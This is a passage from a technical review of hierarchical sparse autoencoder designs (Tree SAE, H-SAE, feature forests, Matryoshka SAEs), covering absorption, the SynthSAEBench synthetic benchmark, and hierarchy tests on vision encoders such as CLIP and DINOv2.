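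The trees have few branches. Each SAE is twice as wide as the previous one and a fifth of its latents have no parent, so each potential parent has about 1.6 children on average. One tree splits "time" into daily and longer timescales, and the daily branch into "today", "day" and parts of the day. But where a parent has just one child, the two could be versions of the same concept rather than a broader concept and a narrower one.

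### Tree SAE: gates inside one dictionary

Cao and colleagues put parents and children in a single dictionary, which they divide into two or four layers. Each latent has a parent in an earlier layer or hangs directly from an imaginary root that is always active. A gate sets a child's activation to zero whenever its parent is silent:

$$f_c^{*} = \begin{cases} f_c & \text{if } f_p^{*} > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

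The gate applies along the whole branch. If golden retriever is under dog and dog is under animal, neither the dog latent nor the golden retriever latent can activate when the animal latent is inactive.

When the golden retriever latent would fire without the dog latent, the gate turns the golden retriever latent off instead of turning the dog latent on. Activation implication then holds perfectly, but neither latent fires on the golden retriever. If the golden retriever, dog and animal latents would each independently miss 5% of golden retrievers, the gates would reduce the golden retriever latent's recall from 0.95 to about 0.86. Avoiding this loss requires a separate mechanism that makes the parent latents fire.

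That is the purpose of the cumulative reconstruction loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \Big\lVert a - \sum_{t=1}^{l} \hat a_t \Big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat a_t$ is the contribution of layer $t$. This is the Matryoshka loss, so Tree SAE is in effect a Matryoshka SAE with gates and assigned parents.

Cao and colleagues argue that this loss also makes the parent relevant to the child. Suppose a child concept has a direction of length 1, and perpendicular parent and child decoder directions can together reconstruct it exactly. Let $S_p$ be the cosine between the parent's direction and the concept's. An ordinary SAE then has no reconstruction error even if $S_p = 0$, when the parent is unrelated to the concept. The cumulative loss adds the error from reconstructing the concept with the parent alone, which is $1 - S_p^2$, so training pushes the parent's direction towards the concept's.

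In this simple case, however, the loss is lowest at $S_p = 1$, where the parent latent represents the child concept and the child latent adds nothing. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen. A dog latent with many breeds under it can't align fully with all of them, so it should represent what they share, but the proof covers only a parent with one child.

The third component moves dead latents, which are those that have not fired for 10 million tokens. A child under a parent that rarely fires has few chances to learn. For each parent, the procedure therefore sums the training loss on the inputs where that parent fires and divides the total by its number of children. It then sets the number of children per parent so that the smallest of these shares is as large as possible.

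Suppose the totals are 90 for "dog" and 40 for "bird", with four children to place. The first goes to "dog" (a share of 90), the second to "dog" again (45 each), the third to "bird" (40) and the fourth to "dog" (30 each), so "dog" gets three children and "bird" gets one. The procedure moves only dead latents. Halfway through training, it attaches any that are still dead to the root, where no gate can turn them off.

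In a test with four layers, reallocation reduced the share of dead latents to nearly zero, while about 8% of the third layer stayed dead without it. Cao and colleagues still list dead latents as a limitation and report more of them than in other SAEs. One reason is that the SAEs in their main comparison applied an extra loss for reviving dead latents only to the first layer, which improved reconstruction but left more latents dead in the other layers. They suggest that a softer gate might solve the problem better than further reallocation.

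#### The comparison on GPT-2 small

Cao and colleagues trained Tree, Matryoshka, TopK and matching-pursuit SAEs with 24,576 latents on layer 5 of GPT-2 small. They varied L0 from 32 to 80, but this was only an upper limit for the matching-pursuit SAEs, which could use fewer latents.

On the first-letter test, Tree and Matryoshka SAEs had similar absorption, well below that of TopK SAEs. Matching-pursuit SAEs had more absorption than TopK SAEs, as Chanin had found on Gemma. They also had the best reconstruction, followed by Tree SAEs. With a dictionary of about 6,000 latents, Tree SAEs had less absorption than Matryoshka SAEs, but the difference disappeared with about 49,000.

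Cao and colleagues' main test counted hierarchical pairs. For 100 parents in each SAE, they collected candidate children and used linear probes to check which pairs met their reconstruction condition. For Tree SAEs, they took candidates from the tree and, separately, from a search for latents that fire together. For the other designs, they could use only the search.

Substantially more parent-child pairs passed the test in Tree SAEs than in any other design, whether the children were chosen by the tree's own links or by the search. The links did slightly better than the search, though Cao and colleagues acknowledge that some of them still failed.

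### When activation implication is a rule

If a gate lets a child latent fire only when its parent does, every parent-child pair has an implication score of 1, even in a random tree, so the score is no evidence of a hierarchy. Suppose a teapot latent is placed under the dog latent. The gate lets it fire only on teapots that appear with a dog. The dog latent is then active whenever the teapot latent is, and the pair scores 1, just as dog and golden retriever do.

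Other measures do show the harm from the wrong link. The teapot latent misses nearly all teapots, so the reconstruction gets worse. Training may then give the latent another meaning that is useful when a dog is present. Tree SAE reallocates latents regardless of whether they resemble their new parents, so any relation in meaning has to develop in this way. In H-SAEs applied to images, Grandien and colleagues found that parents and children consistently fired together, but many of the children had no clear meaning.

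Researchers could remove the gates after training and count how often each child fires without its parent. A low count would mean that the SAE had learned the implication and that the gates were rarely needed to enforce it. Researchers could also measure each child's recall on labelled examples, to detect gates that enforce the implication by stopping the child from firing even when its concept is present.

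The table lists what each design fixes in advance:

| Design | How children get their parents | Activation implication | Mutual exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-SAE | fixed before training | guaranteed | guaranteed within an expert |
| Feature forest | similarity, updated during training | encouraged by the loss | learned |
| Tree SAE | assigned, with dead children moved | guaranteed | learned |

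Tree SAE's result on hierarchical pairs is meant as further evidence because the gate does not directly guarantee the reconstruction condition, but the gate and the condition are not independent. The probe learns from the child's firings, which the gate limits to inputs on which the parent also fires. The probe for the misplaced teapot latent would therefore probably use the dog direction, as with the leash latent, and the dog latent could pass the test. The cumulative loss also pushes the decoder directions towards passing the test. The result shows that Tree SAE does what it was designed to do, but it is weaker evidence that the paired latents represent parent and child concepts.

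The feature forest has no gate to make parents fire with their children, and often they did not. Its improved implication score is therefore informative, although the structural constraint rewards almost the same thing. To test separately whether the links reflected meaning, Luo and colleagues gave a language model example texts that activated each latent in 5,000 linked pairs, and used it to judge whether one concept was a more specific version of the other. This relationship was found more often in the forest than in the separately trained SAEs.

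This is the best evidence in the three studies on what the links mean, but it has two gaps. The prompt did not specify which latent was meant to be the parent, so a link in the wrong direction could still pass. The judge also received only texts on which each latent fired, so a dog latent that never fired on golden retrievers could still look like a good parent.

The first-letter results avoid the circularity because the labels come from outside the SAE. All three designs had less absorption than a standard SAE. But each is also trained with a loss that requires its general latents to reconstruct the input on their own, which is known to reduce absorption even without links. Tree SAE and the Matryoshka SAE share this loss and had similar absorption at most sizes, so the gates may contribute little. Training a Tree SAE with random, fixed links would help separate the effect of the links from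 that of the loss.

In *Digging Deeper*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) used labels for both levels of a hierarchy. They adapted H-SAE to find finer concepts in an image classifier they had trained only on broad ones. In synthetic kitchen scenes, the adapted method found ingredients, such as apples, and variants of them, such as red apples. A second classifier, trained to predict the discovered concepts, had an average ROC-AUC of 0.80 for ingredients and 0.79 for variants. ROC-AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random image containing the concept above a random image without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

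These averages are somewhat inflated because Hill and colleagues counted only discovered concepts that matched a human label with a ROC-AUC above 0.7, though most of the labelled variants did have a match. A gated SAE can therefore find real subcategories, at least when training has already organised the activations around their broader categories.

### Do siblings exclude each other?

In H-SAE, each expert keeps only one child active, so two children of the same parent can never fire together. H-SAE therefore drops one breed when a sentence compares two, and it can represent only one of "husky" and "puppy" when both apply. Hill and colleagues' version lets an expert keep several children active.

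The rule also selects one of an expert's children when none fits. In an H-SAE trained on Gemma's output vectors, the word "Queen" activated a latent for "king" words at 0.53, but the selected child at only about −0.001 (H-SAE allows slightly negative activations). A test that only counts selected children would therefore find a more specific child for every active parent, even when that child contributes almost nothing.

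The feature forest and Tree SAE have no such rule. Luo and colleagues report that sibling features in the forest fired together no more often than in separately trained SAEs, which they attribute to the sparsity penalty.

Siblings in Tree SAEs fire together less than 3% of the time, largely because the number of active latents is limited. In the two-layer Tree SAE with an L0 of 32, at most 26 latents in the first layer and 6 in the second can be active on a token. That leaves fewer than one active child for every four active parents, so two children of the same parent would seldom fire together even if they fired independently.

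## A synthetic test with mutually exclusive siblings

Nobody knows how often two sibling latents should fire together in a language model, so a low rate of joint firing is hard to interpret. Synthetic data avoid this problem. Bussmann and colleagues and Costa and colleagues used synthetic trees with 20 features each, while the standard data set in SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, has 16,384 features. Most of these features are in trees, and two children of the same parent never occur together.

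### Generating one sample

The generator first decides which features fire. It draws a number for each feature from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the feature fires if its number exceeds the threshold

$$\tau_i = \Phi^{-1}(1 - p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability with which the feature should fire and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For a probability of 0.2, the threshold is 0.84, which a fifth of all draws exceed.

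The draws for different features are slightly correlated because each draw is partly a weighted sum of 25 shared random factors. Features with similar weights therefore tend to fire together. At the standard settings, the correlation between two draws is typically about 0.05, positive or negative.

Each feature that fires then gets a strength, drawn from another normal distribution and set to zero if negative. The average strength ranges from 5 for the most common feature to 4 for the rarest.

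So far, nothing stops a golden retriever from appearing without a dog. Three further steps impose the hierarchy. In this example, "dog" has an average strength of 5:

| Step | dog | golden retriever | poodle | bird | eagle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| initial draw | 6.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | – | 4.2 |
| silence children of inactive parents | 6.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | – | – |
| keep one sibling, chosen at random | 6.0 | 4.0 | – | – | – |
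| scale the child by its parent | 6.0 | 4.8 | – | – | – |

The generator silences "eagle" because "bird" is inactive. "Golden retriever" and "poodle" can't both be active, so it picks one at random, in this case "golden retriever". In the last step, "dog" is 1.2 times as strong as usual, so the generator multiplies the strength of "golden retriever" by 1.2. It silences features from the top of each tree down, so when "animal" is inactive, "dog" and every breed are silenced too.

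Finally, the generator adds up the directions of the remaining features, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant offset:

$$a = \sum_i c_i\,d_i + b$$

The SAE receives only $a$. The directions $d_i$ are random vectors of length 1, which the researchers push slightly further apart. Because there are far more features than dimensions, some overlap remains, and the average feature has a cosine of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. A parent's direction is nearly perpendicular to those of its children, so the "golden retriever" direction here has almost no "dog" component and corresponds to the refinement in Park and colleagues' geometry.

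Decode Research's *Training SAEs on Synthetic Data*, the software's documentation, justifies the scaling step by the intuition that if "dog" is much stronger than usual, "golden retriever" should be too. The step also makes absorption easier because it keeps the ratio between the parent's and child's strengths more constant.

### Correcting the firing rates

Two of the steps remove children, so without a correction the children would fire much less often than intended. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compensate by drawing each child more often at the start. They multiply the intended probability $p_i$ of child $i$ by two factors:

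$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{p_{\text{parent}}} \times \Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{p_j}{p_{\text{parent}}}\Big)$$

The first factor makes up for the times when the parent is inactive. The second makes up for the times when a sibling is selected instead, and its sum is the expected number of competing siblings when the parent is active.

Suppose "dog" should fire on 20% of samples and each of four breeds on 4%. The first factor is $1/0.2 = 5$. Each breed has three competitors, each with a conditional probability of $0.04/0.2 = 0.2$, so the second factor is $1 + 3 \times 0.2 = 1.6$. The generator therefore draws each breed with probability $0.04 \times 5 \times 1.6 = 0.32$.

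To find the final rate, consider a sample that contains a dog. If the four draws are independent, at least one breed comes up with probability $1 - 0.68^4 = 0.786$, and exactly one survives. Each breed is equally likely to be the survivor, so its final rate is $0.2 \times 0.786 / 4 = 0.039$, close to the intended 0.04. The same calculation shows what each factor contributes:

| Correction | Initial rate of each breed | Dogs with a breed | Final rate of each breed |
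|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.04 | 15% | 0.0075 |
| parent factor only | 0.20 | 59% | 0.030 |
| both factors | 0.32 | 79% | 0.039 |

The correction is only approximate, and sometimes the intended rates are impossible because mutually exclusive children can't fire more often in total than their parent. In the standard data set, the rarest of the 128 top-level features should fire on about 3.3% of samples, but its four children should each fire on about 1.3%, or 5.3% in total. The correction then draws each child so often that one almost always fires when the parent does, and each child fires on about 0.8% of samples.

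### The standard data set

Each of the 128 trees has one root feature and three levels below it. Every parent has four children, so a tree has $1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85$ features and the whole hierarchy has 10,880. Another 5,504 features don't belong to any tree. The features are ordered from most to least common, with the roots first. The activation vectors have 768 dimensions, as in Pythia-160m, and similar lengths.

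Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with 4,096 latents. If such an SAE learns the 4,096 most common features, it covers the hierarchy as follows. The third column is a calculation from the published settings:

| Level | Features | Average number active | Among the 4,096 most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| roots | 128 | 8.2 | 128 |
| children | 512 | 7.3 | 512 |
| grandchildren | 2,048 | 7.3 | 2,048 |
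| great-grandchildren | 8,192 | 7.0 | 1,408 |
| outside the trees | 5,504 | 4.5 | 0 |

This gives about 34 active features per sample, 25 of them among the 4,096 most common, matching the averages Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report.

The table also shows that an active parent nearly always has an active child, as if almost every dog belonged to one of four known breeds. Complete absorption would then make the representation much sparser, because one latent per active tree could represent the whole branch, reducing the number of active latents from about 25 to about 8. Mutual exclusion also favors absorption, since only one child at a time can supply the parent's direction. SynthSAEBench is therefore a much harder test of absorption than Chanin and colleagues' toy experiment, in which only a fifth of the parent's inputs contained the child.

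Exclusion applies only within a tree. About eight trees are active in a typical sample, so one vector can represent a dog, a car and a tennis racket, but never two breeds of dog. This setup fits descriptions of a single animal and its surroundings better than sentences comparing two breeds.

### Four scores

Because the true features are known, the researchers can compare the latents with them directly:

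- Explained variance measures how much of the variation in the activation vectors the SAE reconstructs.
- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different true feature, choosing the pairs so that the decoder directions match as closely as possible overall. The score is the average cosine similarity of the pairs, ignoring the sign.
- Uniqueness is the number of different true features that the latents match best, divided by the number of latents. It is below 1 if several latents have the same best match.
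- F1 treats each latent as a detector for the true feature that its decoder direction matches best, and averages the result over all latents.

MCC and F1 can diverge. For example, absorption lowers the parent latent's F1 but not its contribution to MCC, because the latent's decoder direction stays correct.

### Matryoshka SAEs come first

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE, each on 200 million samples, with an L0 between 15 and 45 and five training runs per setting. At the true L0 of about 25, the benchmark's results page lists these averages, with F1 at an L0 of 20 for comparison:

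| SAE | F1 | MCC | Explained variance | F1 at L0 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| JumpReLU | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| L1 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.44 |

F1 varied by less than 0.005 between training runs, far less than it varied between designs. This is an advantage over SAEBench, where random variation often hides differences between similar SAEs.

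Even the best SAE, with an F1 of 0.73, is well below the linear probes, which averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The probes had labels, and the researchers tuned a separate threshold for each one, so an SAE can't be expected to match them easily. But the probes show that a single direction and a threshold can detect nearly every one of these features, so overlap between directions is not a good explanation for the SAE's lower score.

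Matching-pursuit SAEs reconstruct best and detect features worst, which matches Chanin's results on Gemma 2 2B. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 with the number of features fixed. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more, and the other designs explained less of the variance. The matching-pursuit SAEs explained more, although their F1 and MCC fell. They were apparently using accidental overlaps between directions to reconstruct the vectors without identifying the features. A more flexible encoder has more opportunities to do this.

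The researchers also replaced the trees with deeper ones that had two children per parent and six levels below the root, and trained all the SAEs with an L0 of 25. The ranking was broadly the same, so it doesn't depend on one particular shape of tree. Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1 and MCC, matching-pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction, and L1 SAEs did poorly on everything.

But this result may depend on the number of roots. The nested dictionaries in the Matryoshka SAE have 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, and both sets of trees have exactly 128 roots. Since the roots are also the most common features, the smallest dictionary has one latent for each of them. With a language model, nobody knows how many top-level concepts there are, so the size of the smallest dictionary would rarely match their number this closely. Repeating the comparison with 50 or 500 roots would show how much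 the match helps.

### What the averages leave open

These results are consistent with Matryoshka SAEs preserving the hierarchy and the other designs failing to, but they don't establish this. None of the results separates parents from children, or absorption from other mistakes.

If the 4,096 latents correspond to the 4,096 most common features, 992 of them are parents whose children also have latents: all 128 roots, all 512 of their children and 352 grandchildren. The average F1 would be 0.88 if every latent scored 0.88, but also if these 992 parents scored 0.5 and all the other latents scored 1. An SAE in the second case would have severe absorption, while one in the first might have none.

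Complete absorption might not lower the average at all. If a parent latent stops firing, training can reuse it for one of the 12,288 rarer features. Both F1 and MCC are averages over latents, so they don't penalise an SAE for leaving out a parent if the freed latent detects something else well. (The required L0 limits how far this can go, because rare features alone can't account for 25 active latents per sample.)

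The best hint of absorption is how F1 changes with L0. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs have a better F1 at an L0 of 20 than at the true value of 25, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute to absorption. An SAE with absorption needs fewer than 25 active latents, so forcing it to use 25 makes some fire where they don't belong. In a later set of SAEs trained on the same data, Chanin found that F1 fell steadily as L0 rose from 15 to 45 for every design except Matryoshka, whose F1 peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30. We would expect this if the Matryoshka SAE had the least absorption.

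But there are other explanations. A higher L0 lets in weaker activations, many of which are false because directions overlap, and the Matryoshka SAE may be better at filtering out the false ones. Measuring the parents' recall directly would settle the question.

The evidence on exclusion is weaker still. When two sibling latents fire together in this data set, at least one is wrong, so these errors would be easy to count. But the average F1 doesn't show whether a poodle latent is wrongly firing on golden retrievers or on cars.

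Chanin used exclusive siblings in the audit of SAEBench, but to test a benchmark rather than the SAEs. For 60 groups of four siblings, Chanin trained a probe for each sibling, removed the latents that mattered most to one probe, and checked whether the other three probes still worked. If an SAE separates siblings well, removing those latents should ideally damage only the first probe. For siblings common enough for the SAEs to represent, the benchmark's score at its usual setting had almost no correlation with MCC (−0.03) and a negative one with F1 (−0.69), so we can't use it to judge which designs keep siblings apart.

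The missing comparisons would be straightforward. The software already has a setting for the share of parents with exclusive children, so one could train the same SAEs with and without exclusion. One could also keep the 16,384 features and remove the trees. If the Matryoshka SAEs lost their lead without the trees, hierarchy would be the likely reason for that lead. The published tests varied overlap, correlation, firing rates, strengths and tree depth, but always kept some hierarchy.

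More variation in the strengths should discourage absorption, so the test that varied them is somewhat relevant to it. MCC did rise for every design, but F1 fell. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso have a simpler explanation that doesn't involve hierarchies: very strong activations make directions easier to learn, while very weak ones are hard to distinguish from the overlap of other features.

### Is the SAE simply too small?

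An SAE with 4,096 latents can't have a separate latent for each of 16,384 features, so it is likely to mix some of them together (feature hedging). The low scores might therefore reflect the SAE's width more than its ability to handle a hierarchy.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that SAEs for language models are always in this position, because a model almost certainly has more features than any SAE has latents. They argue that a good SAE design should recover features cleanly anyway, so they regard imperfect recovery as the problem to solve rather than a flaw in the test.

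This is a reasonable defence of the benchmark as a practical test. But it doesn't help explain the scores, because an SAE that hedges can have the same F1 as one that absorbs. Training a few SAEs with all 16,384 latents would have helped separate hedging from absorption.

Later work shows that F1 can exceed 0.88 at the same width. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026), Chanin describes giving the benchmark to Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed changes to the SAE, trained each version and built on those that worked. Within about two days, and with occasional suggestions from Chanin, it raised F1 to 0.97 and MCC to 0.84, still with 4,096 latents. A reader who had tried the same thing reported an F1 of 0.989, using a method that switches off latents whose removal would barely affect the reconstruction.

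The width seems to limit MCC. When Chanin trained only a decoder with 4,096 latents and gave it the true activations, MCC reached just 0.87. The decoder directions still absorbed some of the features that had no latent. So an SAE of this width can detect its features almost perfectly while its directions remain somewhat mixed.

Claude's version is a modified Matryoshka SAE. One modification is that it sorts the latents during training by how often they fire, putting the most frequent ones in the smallest dictionary. A parent feature is at least as common as any of its children, so a working dog latent will always come before the golden retriever latent. The protection against absorption depends on this order, as the golden retriever example for nested dictionaries showed. Sorting could also backfire, because a dog latent that already fails to fire on most dogs, with breed latents firing instead,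 may be sorted after one of those breed latents.

Even an average F1 of 0.97 doesn't prove that the whole hierarchy is intact, because the average depends little on the most general concepts. The 128 roots make up about a third of the active features in a sample, but only 3% of the latents in the average. If every root latent scored zero and all the others were perfect, the average would still be 0.97, though this pattern is unlikely.

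It is also unclear whether the improvements carry over to language models. Chanin suspects that some of them overfit this one synthetic data set. Results on language models have been mixed so far. One of the main changes, an encoder that refines its first estimate, failed on language models at the setting that had worked best on the synthetic data.

### Nested pairs without siblings

Plascencia tested a simpler hierarchy and got a very different result. The experiment follows a specification by Lionel Levine, who had posed the open problem of when an SAE recovers nested features and when it merges them.

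The data have 256 true features in 64 dimensions, grouped into 128 pairs. In a nested pair, the child can occur only with its parent. The share of nested pairs ranges from none to all. Each parent has only one child, so there are no siblings to exclude each other. Each feature's draw succeeds with probability 1/32, and a nested child fires only if its own draw and its parent's both succeed, which happens on average once in 1,024 samples. Feature strengths are spread evenly between 1 and 2.

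Plascencia trained L1 SAEs and defined two outcomes in advance. Recovery means every true feature has its own latent, with a cosine of at least 0.95 between them. A merge means some latent is almost exactly a combination of two true features and has a cosine of at most 0.9 to either one. A child latent that has fully absorbed an equally strong parent would count as a merge, because its cosine to both the parent and child features is 0.71, but a child latent that has absorbed less than about half of the parent's direction would not.

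None of the 200 SAEs in the main experiment recovered all the features, and none contained a merge. They reconstructed the inputs almost perfectly, but only 0.4% of the possible matches between features and latents reached the required cosine. In each group of 20 runs, the median feature's best match had an average cosine between 0.47 and 0.73. Plascencia calls this outcome a diffuse phase.

Doubling the length of training at the most successful setting raised the median cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729. Plascencia then trained another 3,300 SAEs on small random batches, the usual method in practice, covering every combination of nesting, sparsity penalty and width in the specification. Again there was no recovery and no merge. A third of these SAEs had only 128 latents, too few to recover 256 features, but the rest had enough.

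How can this be reconciled with the clear absorption in Chanin and colleagues' toy experiment, or with an F1 of 0.88 on a much larger hierarchy? The set-ups differ in several ways that matter:

| | SynthSAEBench | Plascencia's main experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True features and dimensions | 16,384 in 768 | 256 in 64 |
| Latents | 4,096 | 256 or 512 |
| Children per parent | four, mutually exclusive | one |
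| Parent's inputs that contain a child | about 90% or more | about 3% |
| True features active per input | 34 | 4 to 8 |
| Latents active per input | 15 to 45 | about 75 to 125 |
| SAE designs | five | L1 only |

Absorption could barely improve sparsity in Plascencia's data. A parent occurs with its child only one time in 32, so even if every pair were nested and every child absorbed its parent, the average number of active features would fall by just 3%, from 4.1 to 4.0. In SynthSAEBench, complete absorption could remove two thirds of the active latents.

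The SAEs were also far from sparse. They used about 75 to 125 latents for a handful of features, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted the penalty during training to reach a chosen L0. A stronger penalty might not have helped. As Plascencia increased it, the match with the true features improved and then declined, and the codes became denser again. This may be because an L1 penalty shrinks activations as well as removing them. The designs that did better on SynthSAEBench avoid this shrinkage, and the L1 SAE was among the worst there too, with an MCC of 0.60.

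The inputs are also harder to separate. With eight features active in 64 dimensions, accidental overlaps add up to noise about 36% as strong as a typical feature, compared with about 21% in SynthSAEBench.

The strict definition of recovery explains part of the contrast, since a single poor match among 256 features counts as failure. No SAE on SynthSAEBench would pass that test either. But the matches were generally poor, so a more lenient threshold would not have changed the result much. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also found low recovery on other synthetic data, where three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

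Plascencia's SAEs failed just as badly when none of the pairs were nested. In the larger set of runs, the best average share of matched features was 4.6% without nesting and 4.5% when every pair was nested, so hierarchy can't be the cause of the failure. The comparison is confounded, though, because nesting also makes the children 32 times rarer. Plascencia proposes a control that keeps their frequency the same.

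The absence of merges is thus weak evidence against absorption. An SAE has to find directions close to the true features before anyone can tell whether a child has absorbed its parent, and these SAEs rarely did. The experiment does show that an SAE can reconstruct its input well while recovering almost none of the true features, even when it has a latent for every feature. Plascencia has not yet tried Matryoshka SAEs or the other newer designs on the same data. Doing so would be quick, since training 20 of the L1 SAEs on small batches took less than ten minutes.

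## What tests on vision models show

Real models don't come with a list of their true features, but some large photograph collections have labels that follow a taxonomy, such as WordNet or the tree of species. The most extensive comparison of SAEs on image encoders, by Grandien and colleagues, infers parents and children from which latents fire together rather than from labels. A few smaller studies compare latents with labelled categories directly.

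### Six designs and three encoders

Grandien and colleagues used CC3M, a set of about three million captioned web images. They trained SAEs on three encoders that had learned in different ways. CLIP learned to match images with captions, DINOv2 learned from images alone, and Gemma 4 E2B is a language model that also accepts images.

For each encoder, the researchers compared a TopK SAE, the two kinds of Matryoshka SAE (nested dictionaries and nested sparsity), MP-SAE, H-SAE and EWG-SAE. EWG-SAE divides its latents into fixed groups and penalizes activity less in the smaller groups, which should lead those groups to represent general concepts. Every SAE had about 6,100 latents, and the researchers counted only the 64 strongest on each input. They trained each SAE three times.

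For CLIP and DINOv2, the researchers used 500,000 images to work out the hierarchy and another 500,000 to score it. For Gemma, which gave 280 vectors per image instead of one, they used 50,000 images to work out the hierarchy and 70,000 to score it.

### Inferring parents from joint firing

The method for finding links comes from Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, who built a hierarchy of concepts for CLIP. Grandien and colleagues required a parent to be active for at least 90% of its child's total activation, then cleaned up the result:

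- They ignored latents that fired on fewer than 20 of the 500,000 images, because a share calculated from so few images is unreliable.
- They dropped top-level latents with fewer than five descendants.
- They dropped any latent linked to 5% or more of all latents (about 307), since such latents often fire on almost everything and mean nothing in particular.
- They removed links that a longer path already implied.

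Using separate images to build and score the hierarchy protects against links that arise by chance in one sample, but the way latents are linked still largely determines the implication score in advance. When Grandien and colleagues linked latents with a different similarity measure, the implication scores were much lower.

Wittenmayer and colleagues also warn that, because cows often stand in fields, a "field" latent could easily become the parent of "cow" when training uses whole images. They avoided this by training on patches, since the cow and the grass are mostly in different patches. Grandien and colleagues used whole-image vectors for CLIP and DINOv2, and some of their links look like the result of shared backgrounds. One parent latent responded mainly to birds in flight against an open sky, and its children included latents for images of the moon and of plants. But the designs compared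 similarly on Gemma's patches, so shared backgrounds probably don't explain the differences between them.

The rule against latents with too many children could also remove the top of a good hierarchy. The researchers applied it before deleting redundant links, so grandchildren counted as children, and a perfect "person" latent might well have more than 307 latents below it. However, leaving out the rule mainly changed the graph for the TopK SAE, so it can't be why most of the other graphs are shallow.

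Wittenmayer and colleagues asked people to rate pairs linked this way in their own SAE, a nested-dictionary Matryoshka SAE with 8,192 latents. The raters judged most pairs to be mostly or fully related. That is an easy test to pass, because fields and cows are also related, though neither is a kind of the other. In a harder test, Wittenmayer and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the five strongest images for each latent and asked it to tell the parent from the child. Among coherent, related pairs, its answer matched the link's direction 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Unless GPT-5.5 was often wrong, a sizeable minority of even these better links point the wrong way.

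### Mostly two levels

On CLIP, the six designs produced very different graphs. The figures are averages over three training runs, and level 1 consists of latents with no parent:

| SAE | Latents in the graph | Links | Children per parent | Deepest level | Latents below level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 3,011 | 13.4 | 3.7 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 2,641 | 15.8 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 1,683 | 17.0 | 3.0 | 2 |
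| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 6,170 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 5,776 | 16.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| MP-SAE | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |

About a third of the plain TopK SAE's latents had a place in the graph. Children were usually more specific than their parents, and siblings resembled one another, so an SAE can learn sensible families of concepts without any training for hierarchy. However, an active parent rarely had an active child, and the activation strengths of parent and child were inconsistent. EWG-SAE was no better, and often slightly worse.

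The same TopK design placed fewer latents in the graph on the other two encoders, with 833 on DINOv2 and 854 on Gemma. Grandien and colleagues conclude that SAE training is the main obstacle because the trends were similar on all three encoders. That is reasonable for the ranking of the designs, but the amount of hierarchy clearly also depends on the encoder.

#### The two Matryoshka designs

Nested dictionaries did well on first-letter tasks and synthetic trees, but on vision models they produced a graph half the size of the TopK SAE's, with parents and children that were about equally general. Grandien and colleagues suggest that nesting dictionaries reduces absorption but limits joint firing to rather abstract latents. Their data can't really confirm that nesting reduces absorption, because the way they build the graph largely determines the implication score. The better evidence for this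 still comes from language models.

Among the graphs inferred from joint firing, the one for nested sparsity was by far the largest and deepest. This is surprising because its loss has no term that specifically keeps a dog latent active when a golden retriever latent could replace it. The likely explanation is that this SAE is under much less pressure to be sparse. Grandien and colleagues trained it to reconstruct each image with 64 active latents, then 128, and so on up to all 6,144, and the higher limits leave plenty of room for both parent and child. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) introduced the design in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* and trained an SAE of the same width on CLIP. With no limit on active latents at test time, about 17% of its latents, or roughly 1,050, were active on an average ImageNet photograph.

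Keeping only the 64 strongest latents for scoring makes the SAEs equally sparse in the test, but not in training. The nested-sparsity SAE's looser limit on active latents during training did little harm to reconstruction on CLIP, where it left 11.2% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11.0% for the TopK SAE. Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent parents may be more useful than a sparser one without them. Training a TopK SAE with several hundred active latents would show how much of the improvement comes from nesting and how much from the looser limit.

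#### Birds and pools

In one example from the nested-sparsity SAE, a top-level latent responds to birds and has children for various types of bird. One of these is a chicken latent, which has its own children for roosters, hens and eggs. This three-level branch is sensible, although an egg isn't a kind of chicken. The bird latent also has a child for angels, presumably because of the wings and feathers.

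Another latent stands for "pool". Its children respond to swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, and the billiards latent has two narrower children. Swimming pools and billiard tables look different, but CLIP learned from English captions, which use the same word for both.

Measured against WordNet, this grouping is a mistake by the SAE, since no taxonomy puts billiards and swimming under one concept. But if CLIP itself places the two close together, the SAE has correctly recovered part of how the model represents them. One could check by looking for the same family in DINOv2, which was trained without captions and so should keep the two apart.

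The deeper levels are less convincing than these examples suggest. In the nested-sparsity SAE, latents became clearly more specific from level 1 to level 2 but hardly any more specific below that. Top-level latents also rarely fired together with any of their children, while parents further down often did.

#### Matching pursuit and H-SAE

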